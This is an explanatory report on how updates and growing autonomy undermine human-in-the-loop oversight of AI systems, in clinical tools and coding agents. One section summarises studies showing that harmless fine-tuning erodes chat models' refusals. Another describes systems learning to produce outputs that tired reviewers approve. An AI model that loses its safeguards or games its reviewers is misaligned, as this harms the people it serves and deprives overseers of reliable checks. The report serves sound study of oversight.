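Evidence from a deployed tool suggests a smaller effect. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented harm, then used the results to simulate retraining. AUC fell by less than 2% at each simulated retraining, whereas Vaid and colleagues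 found a 9.5% fall after one.

The Toronto estimate is probably the better guide to a single update because it is based on what clinicians did with real alerts. But Colacci and colleagues also found that the losses add up, and could reach 10% after five yearly retrainings.

A model's mistakes can enter the records too. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that wrongly labels a patient in intensive care as terminally ill. Doctors move the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. The next version of the model learns from that record. Measured against such records, the model can seem stable or even improving while it is getting worse.

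In their simulations, Adam and colleagues mostly assumed the worst case, in which every such false alarm becomes a recorded death. They also tested a model whose errors people corrected half the time, at random. It deteriorated less than a model that initially made half as many errors but had nobody to correct them. A doctor who resists the tool's bad advice may therefore reduce the deterioration of later versions as well as protect the patient.

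Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that repeated retraining can settle down even when a model strongly influences its own data, provided that part of the outcome, such as a patient's underlying illness, does not depend on the model. But a model can settle at a worse level than it started from, as the simulated intensive-care model did.

The same distortion can mislead a hospital that never updates its model. In another simulation, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, the measured AUC of an unchanged model fell because treatment had prevented the outcomes the model predicted. The hospital might then retrain or discard a model that was working well. Conversely, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models that stay accurate while their use harms patients. This can happen if doctors withhold treatment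 from everyone with a poor predicted outcome, because those patients will then tend to do badly, as predicted.

### Safeguards lost to harmless training

Developers of chat models train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a robbery. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) reported that later fine-tuning could weaken these refusals even if the new data contained nothing harmful. Harmless data did less damage than malicious data, but a well-meaning company could weaken its model's refusals this way by accident.

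Newer experiments show how much depends on the data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using five harmless datasets. They counted a version as weakened if the share of harmful requests it complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, and 84 versions met that test. For seven of the models, they used a common low-cost method that trains a small set of added weights, and ran it three times with each dataset:

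| Training data | Weakened versions, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 21 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 18 |
| Programming instructions (Code-Alpaca) | 15 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 0 |

One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After training on 1,600 examples from one of the instruction datasets, it complied with between 34% and 59%. When Cao and colleagues retrained all of its weights instead, compliance reached 84% in one version.

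Repeating the same training on the same model with a different random starting point also changed compliance, by 5 points in a typical case and by as much as 26. A regulator who approves a training procedure therefore cannot assume that every version it produces will be equally safe, and someone has to test each one.

The weakened models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the internal states of each original model and applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. In all 138 versions, it separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly at the end of the user's request. Just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk, most of all in the versions that refused less. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the link between detecting a harmful request and refusing it.

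In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar explanation in a different way. They found that after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, some models gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7% of harmful requests, while accuracy on ordinary science questions fell by only about 10%. A few safety examples could restore the refusals, so a vendor that notices the problem may be able to fix it easily.

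A vendor that tests only the tool's main job may not notice that an update has made it less safe. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a multilingual model to summarise news improved its summaries but raised its measured rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 4.5 percentage points. In a related experiment with a different fine-tune, random changes of the same size to the model produced no detectable rise, so the size of an update is a poor guide to its effect on safety.

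Training models on medical data has had mixed results. In the study by Cao and colleagues, training on exam questions did little harm. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning improved safety in one family of models, UltraMedical, and reduced it in three others.

These studies mostly concern requests that a model should refuse. An antibiotic tool built on a language model would depend on subtler safeguards, such as declining to suggest a dose when the kidney results are missing. The studies do not show how often fine-tuning would weaken such a safeguard, but they give the vendor good reason to test it after every update.

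### How small losses add up

Even careful testing can let a system get worse over time if each test allows a small loss. The FDA gives the example of a patient monitor, with a sensitivity of 90% and a non-inferiority margin of 2 percentage points. If the maker compares each update with the version before it, sensitivity could fall to 88% after the first update, 86% after the second, and 70% after the tenth, with every update within the margin. Comparing each update with the original version instead would require sensitivity to stay at or above 88%.

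In general, for an original sensitivity *s*, a margin *d* and *n* updates, the lowest permitted sensitivity is:

- *s* − *nd*, if the maker compares each update with the previous version;
- *s* − *d*, if the maker compares each update with the original.

A fall to 70% is unlikely, because a properly designed test allows for sampling error, and a version that has truly lost the full 2 points will usually fail it. Smaller losses are more likely to pass. Suppose an update lowers true sensitivity from 90% to 89%, and the maker uses the same 95% confidence test as before. The update has about a 19% chance of passing with 1,000 real episodes and about an 89% chance with 10,000, because a larger test can show more reliably that the loss is under 2 points. Ten updates that each lost 1 point would lower the monitor's sensitivity to 80%.

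Luck can make this worse, because a version that should have failed may happen to pass and become the standard for the next comparison. Comparing every version with the original keeps the standard fixed.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call the gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it was compared with. They simulated several policies for approving updates automatically. To pass, an update had to be no more than 5 points worse than the comparison version on both sensitivity and specificity, and better on at least one of them.

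In their first test, a manufacturer proposed updates that each lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other. By alternating between the two measures, it made both of them 1.25 points worse with every second update. In another test, the proposed updates improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better. Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with these average results:

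| Approval policy | Final sensitivity, steadily worsening updates | Final sensitivity, updates that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with a limit on expected errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing updates with the current version failed in the first test, where the policy approved about nine updates and lost more than 7 points. Comparing them with the original did badly in the second test because, once the model had improved well beyond the original, a new version could lose much of that gain and still pass. The FDA's advice to compare each update with both the original and the current version addresses both problems.

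The policy in the last row did well in both tests. It requires each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It also sets stricter tests when there are many proposals, so that the expected number of bad approvals stays below 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. However, when a manufacturer proposed large improvements in quick succession, this policy approved them more slowly than the simpler ones did.

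The policy's guarantee also depends on a stable patient population, which a drifting system lacks. Feng and colleagues tested the policy under conditions that kept changing which model was better. It ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating, because some bad updates looked good when tested. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), sets out to design approval rules for shifting populations.

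Feng and colleagues doubt that full automation can provide both fast updates and lasting protection. They suggest that experts do a thorough review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. The simulations support this approach, which resembles the periodic check Schnurr proposed for the EU.

### Do products now learn in their weights?

Language models have become better at learning continually, but no method yet does everything a deployed product would need. According to Hou and colleagues, researchers have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on new text with almost no loss of performance on the old text, by mixing in a small share of the original data. Self-distillation has also preserved skills over a short series of tasks.

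Keeping old skills can conflict with correcting old facts. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* also describes a test in which models had to learn the facts that changed across four snapshots of Wikipedia, taken between November 2025 and February 2026, and retain the rest. Methods based on distillation struggled to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, adapted better but was sensitive to errors in the rewards. For the antibiotic tool, a method that protected its knowledge of rare infections might also preserve advice that a new resistant strain had made dangerous.

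Most language-model products probably do not change their weights as people use them. Tablan and Taylor (2026) write in *Learning on the Job* that the models behind AI agents are frozen at deployment, though their paper is not a survey of the market. They built a system that turns each completed task into short written rules, stores them outside the model, and retrieves the relevant ones later. Success rates for Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 rose as the memory filled, but did not improve without it. Tablan and Taylor work for a company that specialises in such memory, so they have an interest in this approach.

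Other researchers favour a similar division. *RADE* (2026), a proposed design for safer language-model systems, keeps recent facts and users' preferences in external memory. It changes the weights less often, only for stable patterns, and accompanies these changes with tests for lost abilities. Hou and colleagues also describe a broad shift towards memory, reusable skills and instructions stored outside the model.

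Evidence from medicine is limited. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026) reviews systems that clinicians can correct or guide after deployment. It started with 3,466 records and found only 15 studies that met its criteria.

Stored memory helps oversight because a person can read a written rule and delete it, which nobody can do with a number in a neural network. But it also makes changes easier to overlook. If the antibiotic tool stored the rule "patients on ward 6 usually need a lower dose", its advice would change while the model's version number stayed the same.

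A system's memory can also outlast its model. Tablan and Taylor found that each of their two models benefited from rules the other had collected. A vendor could therefore replace the foundation model and keep what the product had learned, including any bad rules.

### What the label misses

None of these changes alters the declared human role, so a human-in-the-loop label stays the same. The label also stays the same when updates improve a system, such as when retraining cut bed error by 40% in Western Australia.

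The changes affect the reviewer in different ways. If the patient monitor's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss 200 of every 1,000 real episodes instead of 100, and answering every alarm would not help a nurse catch the additional 100. The simulated intensive-care model instead produced more false alarms, which would all reach the staff, who would have to pick out the real emergencies from a longer list.

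## Can the human reviewer keep up with a changing system?

The harm an update does depends partly on how many of the system's mistakes the reviewer catches. For the hospital's antibiotic tool, the share of recommendations that are wrong and still reach a patient is:

$$\text{errors that get through} = \text{error rate} \times \text{share of errors the doctor misses}$$

Suppose the old version is wrong in 10% of cases and doctors catch 80% of its errors. The new version is wrong in only 4% of cases, but doctors catch just 40% of its errors. For every 1,000 recommendations:

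| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 40 |
| Caught by doctors | 80 | 16 |
| Reaching patients | 20 | 24 |

The new version of the tool makes 60% fewer errors, but the share of cases with errors that doctors miss rises from 2% to 2.4%. Doctors would have to catch at least half of the new version's errors to keep patients as safe as before.

These numbers are illustrative, and a fall from 80% to 40% is steep. Doctors might catch fewer errors because the new version fails on cases where they don't expect it to, because they have come to trust the tool, or because they have lost practice at judging cases themselves. The evidence for each explanation is different.

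### Errors in unfamiliar places

People who work with a tool learn where it tends to fail. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting its predictions for them.

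Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it adds no new errors. They measure how close an update comes to this with a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

In the antibiotic example, the old version is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 960. If both are right in 870 cases, the score is 870/900, or about 97%. Despite this high score, 30 of the new version's 40 errors are in cases that the old version got right. If doctors still caught 8 of the 10 familiar errors but only 8 of the 30 new ones, their catch rate would be 16/40, or 40%, as in the table.

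To test the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game with an AI assistant called Marvin, which judged whether objects were defective. A worker earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. A worker who worked out the answer without Marvin was always right but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its answers would break even on average. To make money, a worker had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

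Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers the update was compatible and only narrowed Marvin's errors, for example to small blue squares. For others it introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. The compatible update improved the team's results, but the incompatible one left the team worse off than no update, because the workers had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

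The game made relearning easy, since workers saw the result of every choice at once. A doctor who accepts the wrong antibiotic may find out days later or never. At ten recommendations a week, the doctor would also need seven or eight weeks to see as many cases as the workers saw after the update. But a doctor can often see that a recommendation is wrong without knowing when the tool tends to err, whereas the workers couldn't judge an object by looking at it.

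Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility on real data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. They trained one model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. The replacement always performed better overall, but the compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Yearly retraining would usually add much less data, so compatibility would probably be higher.

Developers can improve the score by penalizing the new model during training for errors on cases that the old version got right. In these experiments, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy one could make the new model noticeably less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the method to individual users but does not replicate the experiment with people.

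A later experiment used a real change of model. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify faces in photographs from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches, and the software switched at random between two Microsoft face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021. After every search except the first, participants said whether the model had changed. They were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of the cases where it had not.

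The newer model was clearly better at finding matches. Participants identified 63% of the correct matches in their search results with the newer model and 56% with the older one, and they made false matches about as often with both. So the update helped a little, and the experiment did not reproduce the loss that Bansal and colleagues found. But eight searches gave people little time to learn the older model's weaknesses, so they had formed few habits that the update could disrupt.

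Vaccaro and others surveyed more than a hundred studies and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it elsewhere. Wilson and colleagues infer from this survey that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. That doesn't quite follow, because the survey compared each team with its better member. A team could fall further behind an improving model and still make fewer mistakes than it used to.

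### Trusting the tool too much

Reviewers may also miss errors because they defer to the tool. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on this automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

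| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is roughly how a bad update would look to a reviewer, because a tool that had earned trust began to fail. But the researchers made up the suggestions, and made them wrong far more often than a real product's would be. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their ratings. The experiment shows that even experts can be misled, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic.

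Reviewers can also be misled when an AI fails to flag a problem. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided.

These are the closest real figures to the fall in the opening example. If an update had the same effect on the doctors who use the antibiotic tool, the share of errors they missed would rise from 29% to 61%. The new version would have to make less than half as many errors as the old one to keep patients equally safe. But the experiment compared AI with no AI, not an old version with a new one. It was also small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

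AI assistance as a whole looks better in large trials. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard reading by two radiologists. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse. Even if automation bias led radiologists to miss some cancers, screening with AI support still found more overall. But the trial tested only one AI system, so its results don't establish that the next version would work as well with the same radiologists.

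A more accurate model doesn't always make its users more accurate. Sánchez also reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that doctors had used poor prompts or dismissed correct advice, but did not test either explanation. A better model could therefore bring a hospital little benefit if doctors reject its correct advice, and it could still cause harm if they follow its mistakes.

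### Losing practice

A reviewer who relies on the tool for years may become worse at judging cases without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. According to Sánchez, the study covered 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without AI. In the three months before their clinics introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

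The 95% confidence interval for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the study had no comparison group that never used AI, and differences in patients or season between the two periods may have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

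A prospective trial in Norway did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

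| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's result changed significantly between the first period and the last, but the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last period. That group's patients were also older by then, and growths are more common in older patients. Doctors also gain experience over two years, which could hide a loss.

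Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would help a hospital that drops its tool, but a human-in-the-loop reviewer keeps using one, as the Polish doctors did.

Other results are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and others in which doctors' detection rates without AI held up over three years after their clinic introduced it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-assisted training improved trainees' later examinations, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. The evidence makes loss of skill a plausible risk of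 using AI, but not an established effect. It also all concerns one procedure, and none of these studies measured how well doctors catch a tool's mistakes. Still, a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided will probably also find fewer of those the software misses.

### When approval becomes training data

Weak review can also damage the next version of the tool. Suppose the antibiotic vendor retrains its model each January and treats every doctor-approved recommendation as correct. If 100 of the old version's recommendations were wrong and doctors caught 80, the training data would contain 80 corrections and 20 mistakes marked as correct. If doctors caught only 40, it would contain 60 such mistakes.

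Suppose all 100 were the same mistake, such as too high a dose for patients with weak kidneys. Attentive doctors would correct most of them, so the new version could learn the lower dose, while deferential doctors would approve most of them, and training would reinforce the mistake. Successful treatment can also distort a hospital's records of outcomes, but this error enters the record earlier, when the doctor approves the dose.

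The vendor's statistics might not reveal the problem. If the vendor counted rejected recommendations as errors, a tool that was wrong in 10% of cases would appear to be wrong in 8% with attentive doctors and 4% with deferential ones. The vendor could present the lower figure as evidence that the tool needed less review.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a cycle in which a system learns to produce what tired reviewers approve, and they recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of review quality. The cycle could also affect how the system presents its advice, for example by favouring confident summaries that are easy to skim.

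*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a field study in which a university lecturer took a similar precaution. Eight tutors spent three months reviewing conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. The lecturer did not feed the tutors' comments straight back into the assistant, wanting first to know how good the comments were and how they might change its behaviour. A hospital could similarly have a specialist recheck a random sample of approved recommendations before the vendor trained on any of them.

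### Do the rules expect too much of reviewers?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) criticises the whole approach for assuming that "people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making" (quoted by Wilson and colleagues). Green argues that this assumption is both unproven and harmful, because a government agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the official who reviews its output, and avoid responsibility for the damage.

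The experiments on automation bias support Green's doubts, and updates make the problem worse. Even if an agency had shown that its officials could catch an algorithm's errors, it would have shown this only for the version they reviewed.

Wilson and colleagues call misuse of the "human in the loop" label "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They argue that the loop metaphor leads people to confuse being informed with being in control. Someone whose colleagues keep them "in the loop" receives information but usually doesn't have to act on it, unlike a person in an engineer's control loop, who does. A doctor who receives every recommendation and never changes one is well informed but has no effect on treatment. Wilson and colleagues therefore want anyone who uses the phrase to explain what effect the person has and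 the evidence for it.

Faas and colleagues cite a taxonomy by Baum and Laux in which a person who must approve every output is part of the process that produces it. On this account, there is no oversight if the person approves outputs routinely, even though the human-in-the-loop label is literally true.

Mitchell and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are for the rare case the machine can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues write mainly about AI agents, which may need a person to approve many actions in a row, but the argument also applies to the antibiotic tool. A doctor who once chose 20 antibiotics a week and now approves 20 recommendations gets far less practice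 at choosing.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long plan, and that the technology is changing too fast for people to catch up. The second reply also applies to simpler tools. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' game did adapt to the new Marvin, but they had 75 rounds to do it. Doctors might adapt to a tool that changes once a year, but if it changes every week, they could still be learning one version's weaknesses when the next arrives.

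Green's criticism seems sound, but the claim that oversight generally wears people down goes beyond the evidence, given the mixed results from colonoscopy. A weak reviewer can also still help. In the opening example, doctors who catch only 40% of the new version's errors reduce the harmful errors that reach patients from 4% of recommendations to 2.4%. The danger is that a hospital assumes its doctors catch 80% and therefore accepts a riskier tool or more frequent updates.

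### What can help, and how strong is the evidence?

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers when the tool has changed, but little evidence shows that this alone helps them catch errors. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues followed ten regular users of a photo-identification website who knew that it had added a new model and could switch between the two. Over two weeks, they preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Comparing the models let some users notice a match that one had found and the other had missed, but the study recorded only users' preferences, not whether their identifications were right.

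There is better evidence for showing people what has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with 280 people and a simple computer game in which an AI player collected coloured balls and avoided lava. Participants corrected the player's moves, and the software used the corrections to choose a new version. Most participants then watched the old and new versions side by side and decided which to keep. Some saw them on the game board they had just corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

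The choice of board mattered most when the new version was worse overall. Participants who saw the board with the largest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the familiar original board. The second group therefore accepted more than half of the harmful updates, even though the researchers had warned all participants that updates could make the player worse. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, so asking users whether an explanation helped is a poor way to test it.

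The antibiotic vendor could use the same idea by showing doctors 20 past patients for whom the two versions gave very different advice. It would have to choose the patients fairly, since it could easily pick 20 for whom the new version looked better. Solomon and colleagues studied a game with a known score and players who were not experts, so hospitals would need to test the method on doctors. Another group in the experiment received only a written notice of each update, but its members could not reject updates, so the results don't show how well notice works by itself.

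Changes to the screen reviewers use every day might also help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's. A doctor who has already written down one antibiotic will at least notice if the tool recommends another. This takes more time, and Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

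Adding explanations helps less than it seems to. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations that software calculates after the model has made its prediction. They can make a doctor trust the advice more without making it easier to tell good advice from bad.

Improving the interface also has limits. Faas and colleagues made six changes to the tutors' interface near the end of their study. A filter let the tutors choose which conversations to focus on and made the work more interesting, and a sharing feature gave them more contact with one another. But they still doubted that their comments made any difference, because they couldn't see the assistant change in response. The study was small and did not test whether the tutors caught more errors.

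The trial that Sánchez reviews offers no direct support for training human reviewers. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received language-model advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it. General training also may not be enough for a system that changes, because a doctor needs to know where the current version fails.

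Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the work without AI. This recommendation rests mostly on the idea that skills need practice. The Norwegian results fit that idea, since the doctors performed about as well after the AI was removed as before it was introduced, but the trial did not test regular practice. A hospital could test it cheaply by having each doctor choose antibiotics without AI one day a week and comparing the choices with a specialist's.

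None of these remedies is certain to work, so a hospital needs to measure how many errors its doctors catch. Review times and rejection rates are easy to collect but ambiguous, and Mitchell and colleagues admit that managers could misuse them to monitor staff. A more direct method is to plant known errors among the recommendations and count how many the reviewer catches. With 50 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 80%.

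To test its doctors with planted errors, the hospital would have to use past cases or make sure that no planted error could reach a patient. It would also need new errors after every update, because doctors who spot the old version's typical mistakes may miss those of the new one. The vendor is in the best position to supply these errors, since it can test the new version on thousands of cases and see where it fails, but only the hospital can find out whether its doctors notice them.

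## What does the label mean when an AI agent is given more autonomy?

The antibiotic tool makes one recommendation at a time, and the hospital requires a doctor to approve each one. An AI agent carries out a long series of actions, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages, and its user can often choose which of them need approval. The agent's label can therefore change from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" in an afternoon, even though its model and version number stay the same.

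### One coding agent over five weeks

Suppose a developer at a retail chain uses a coding agent to maintain the company's careers website, where people apply for shop jobs.

1. In the first week, the developer keeps the default settings. The agent proposes each action, such as changing a line of code or running a test, and waits for approval. The human is in the loop.
2. In the second week, the developer switches on automatic approval, watches the actions scroll past and stops the agent when something looks wrong. The human is now on the loop.
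3. In the third week, the developer connects the agent to the database of job applications, so that it can reproduce faults that applicants report.
4. In the fourth week, the developer lets the agent publish changes to the live website.
5. In the fifth week, the developer gives the agent a list of 40 faults at six in the evening and goes home. Until morning, the human is out of the loop.

The label changes in the second week and again in the fifth, when the developer changes no settings and only sets a longer task. The label stays the same in the third and fourth weeks, but a mistake can now delete people's applications or break the site for every visitor.

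*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes "autonomy", how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user, from "agency", the agent's capacity to form and carry out intentions, which depends partly on its tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. Automatic approval gives the careers-site agent more autonomy, while the database connection gives it more agency. The loop labels describe only autonomy, so they don't reflect the database connection.

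### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The last column adds the closest loop label:

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Closest loop label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work; the agent helps on request and does nothing else without approval | In the loop |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | On the loop for the agent's share |
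| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks, but may be unable to take over | On the loop |
| 4 | Approver | Solves problems the agent can't, and approves actions marked as consequential | In the loop for those actions only |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the logs and switch the agent off | On the loop if someone is watching, otherwise out |

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person approves every action. The "approver" at level 4, close to the most autonomous end of the scale, approves only the exceptions. A company that says "a person approves the agent's actions" could be describing level 1 or level 4.

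Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They illustrate this by giving an agent with a fixed model and tools the same request at different levels of autonomy, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3, the agent drafts a plan and asks which parts of the literature to explore further. At level 4, it interrupts the user only for things like a password or the format of the report, and at level 5 it delivers the finished report.

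Other schemes tie autonomy more closely to capability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, Morris and others suggest that AI will reach higher levels of autonomy as it becomes more capable. They also name the levels after the AI's role instead of the user's. Their level 2, "AI as a consultant", is an AI that acts only when a person calls on it. At Feng's level 3, the person is the consultant and the agent does most of the work, so two companies could both report a "consultant-level" agent and mean very different things.

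The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) sorts agents that companies build for their own use into risk tiers. It adopts Feng's five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones, but a company that classified the careers-site agent in its first week would have chosen the controls for level 1.

Other researchers doubt that a single scale is enough. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in fields such as telecoms, defence, banking and aviation. Two of the researchers had earlier proposed a five-level ladder for autonomous software engineering, but the interviews persuaded them that a ladder hides too much. Their new model has eight scales, which measure things such as how much authority the agent has, how people oversee it, how it is contained and whether people can trace what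 it did. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that trouble comes from mismatches between the scales, such as wide authority with weak containment.

On these scales, the careers-site agent gained authority in the third and fourth weeks while oversight stayed the same, which is the kind of mismatch they mean. The interviews also suggest that careful organisations don't hand over control all at once. One consultant described a customer who wanted an underwater vehicle that would run itself at the press of a button. The consultant said the project would have to be split into 250 parts that engineers could test.

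Mitchell and colleagues object that schemes based on roles leave out how demanding each role is. An approver at level 4 may make fewer decisions than an operator, but each one is harder. When the agent asks whether it may delete a database table, the developer has to work out what it has done in the past two hours and what it plans to do next. An operator would already know this because they directed every step.

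### Who can certify a setting?

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy an agent may have, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it, perhaps through a faster procedure if the change was minor. Under this rule, connecting the careers-site agent to the applications database would prompt a new check, which the human-in-the-loop label does not require.

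Automatic approval is harder to deal with, because the user switches it on after the certificate is issued. The certificate would have to cover the most autonomous mode the product offers, so a product with an automatic mode could hardly get a level 1 certificate, even if most customers never used that mode. A vendor that wanted a low level would have to remove the setting or let only an administrator change it.

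The proposed test for an agent's level also mixes autonomy with capability. An evaluator would first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually add help from a user until the agent succeeded often enough. An agent that succeeded alone would be at level 5. But an agent built to run alone that kept failing would get a lower level because it needed help to pass. The lower level would make it look safer, even though it is likely to fail while nobody is watching.

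### How approvals change with experience

The best public evidence on how people use these settings is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

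A human-in-the-loop label based on Claude Code's default would therefore have been wrong for about a fifth of new users' sessions and more than two fifths of the most experienced users' sessions. The product's category varied between users, and from day to day for the same user.

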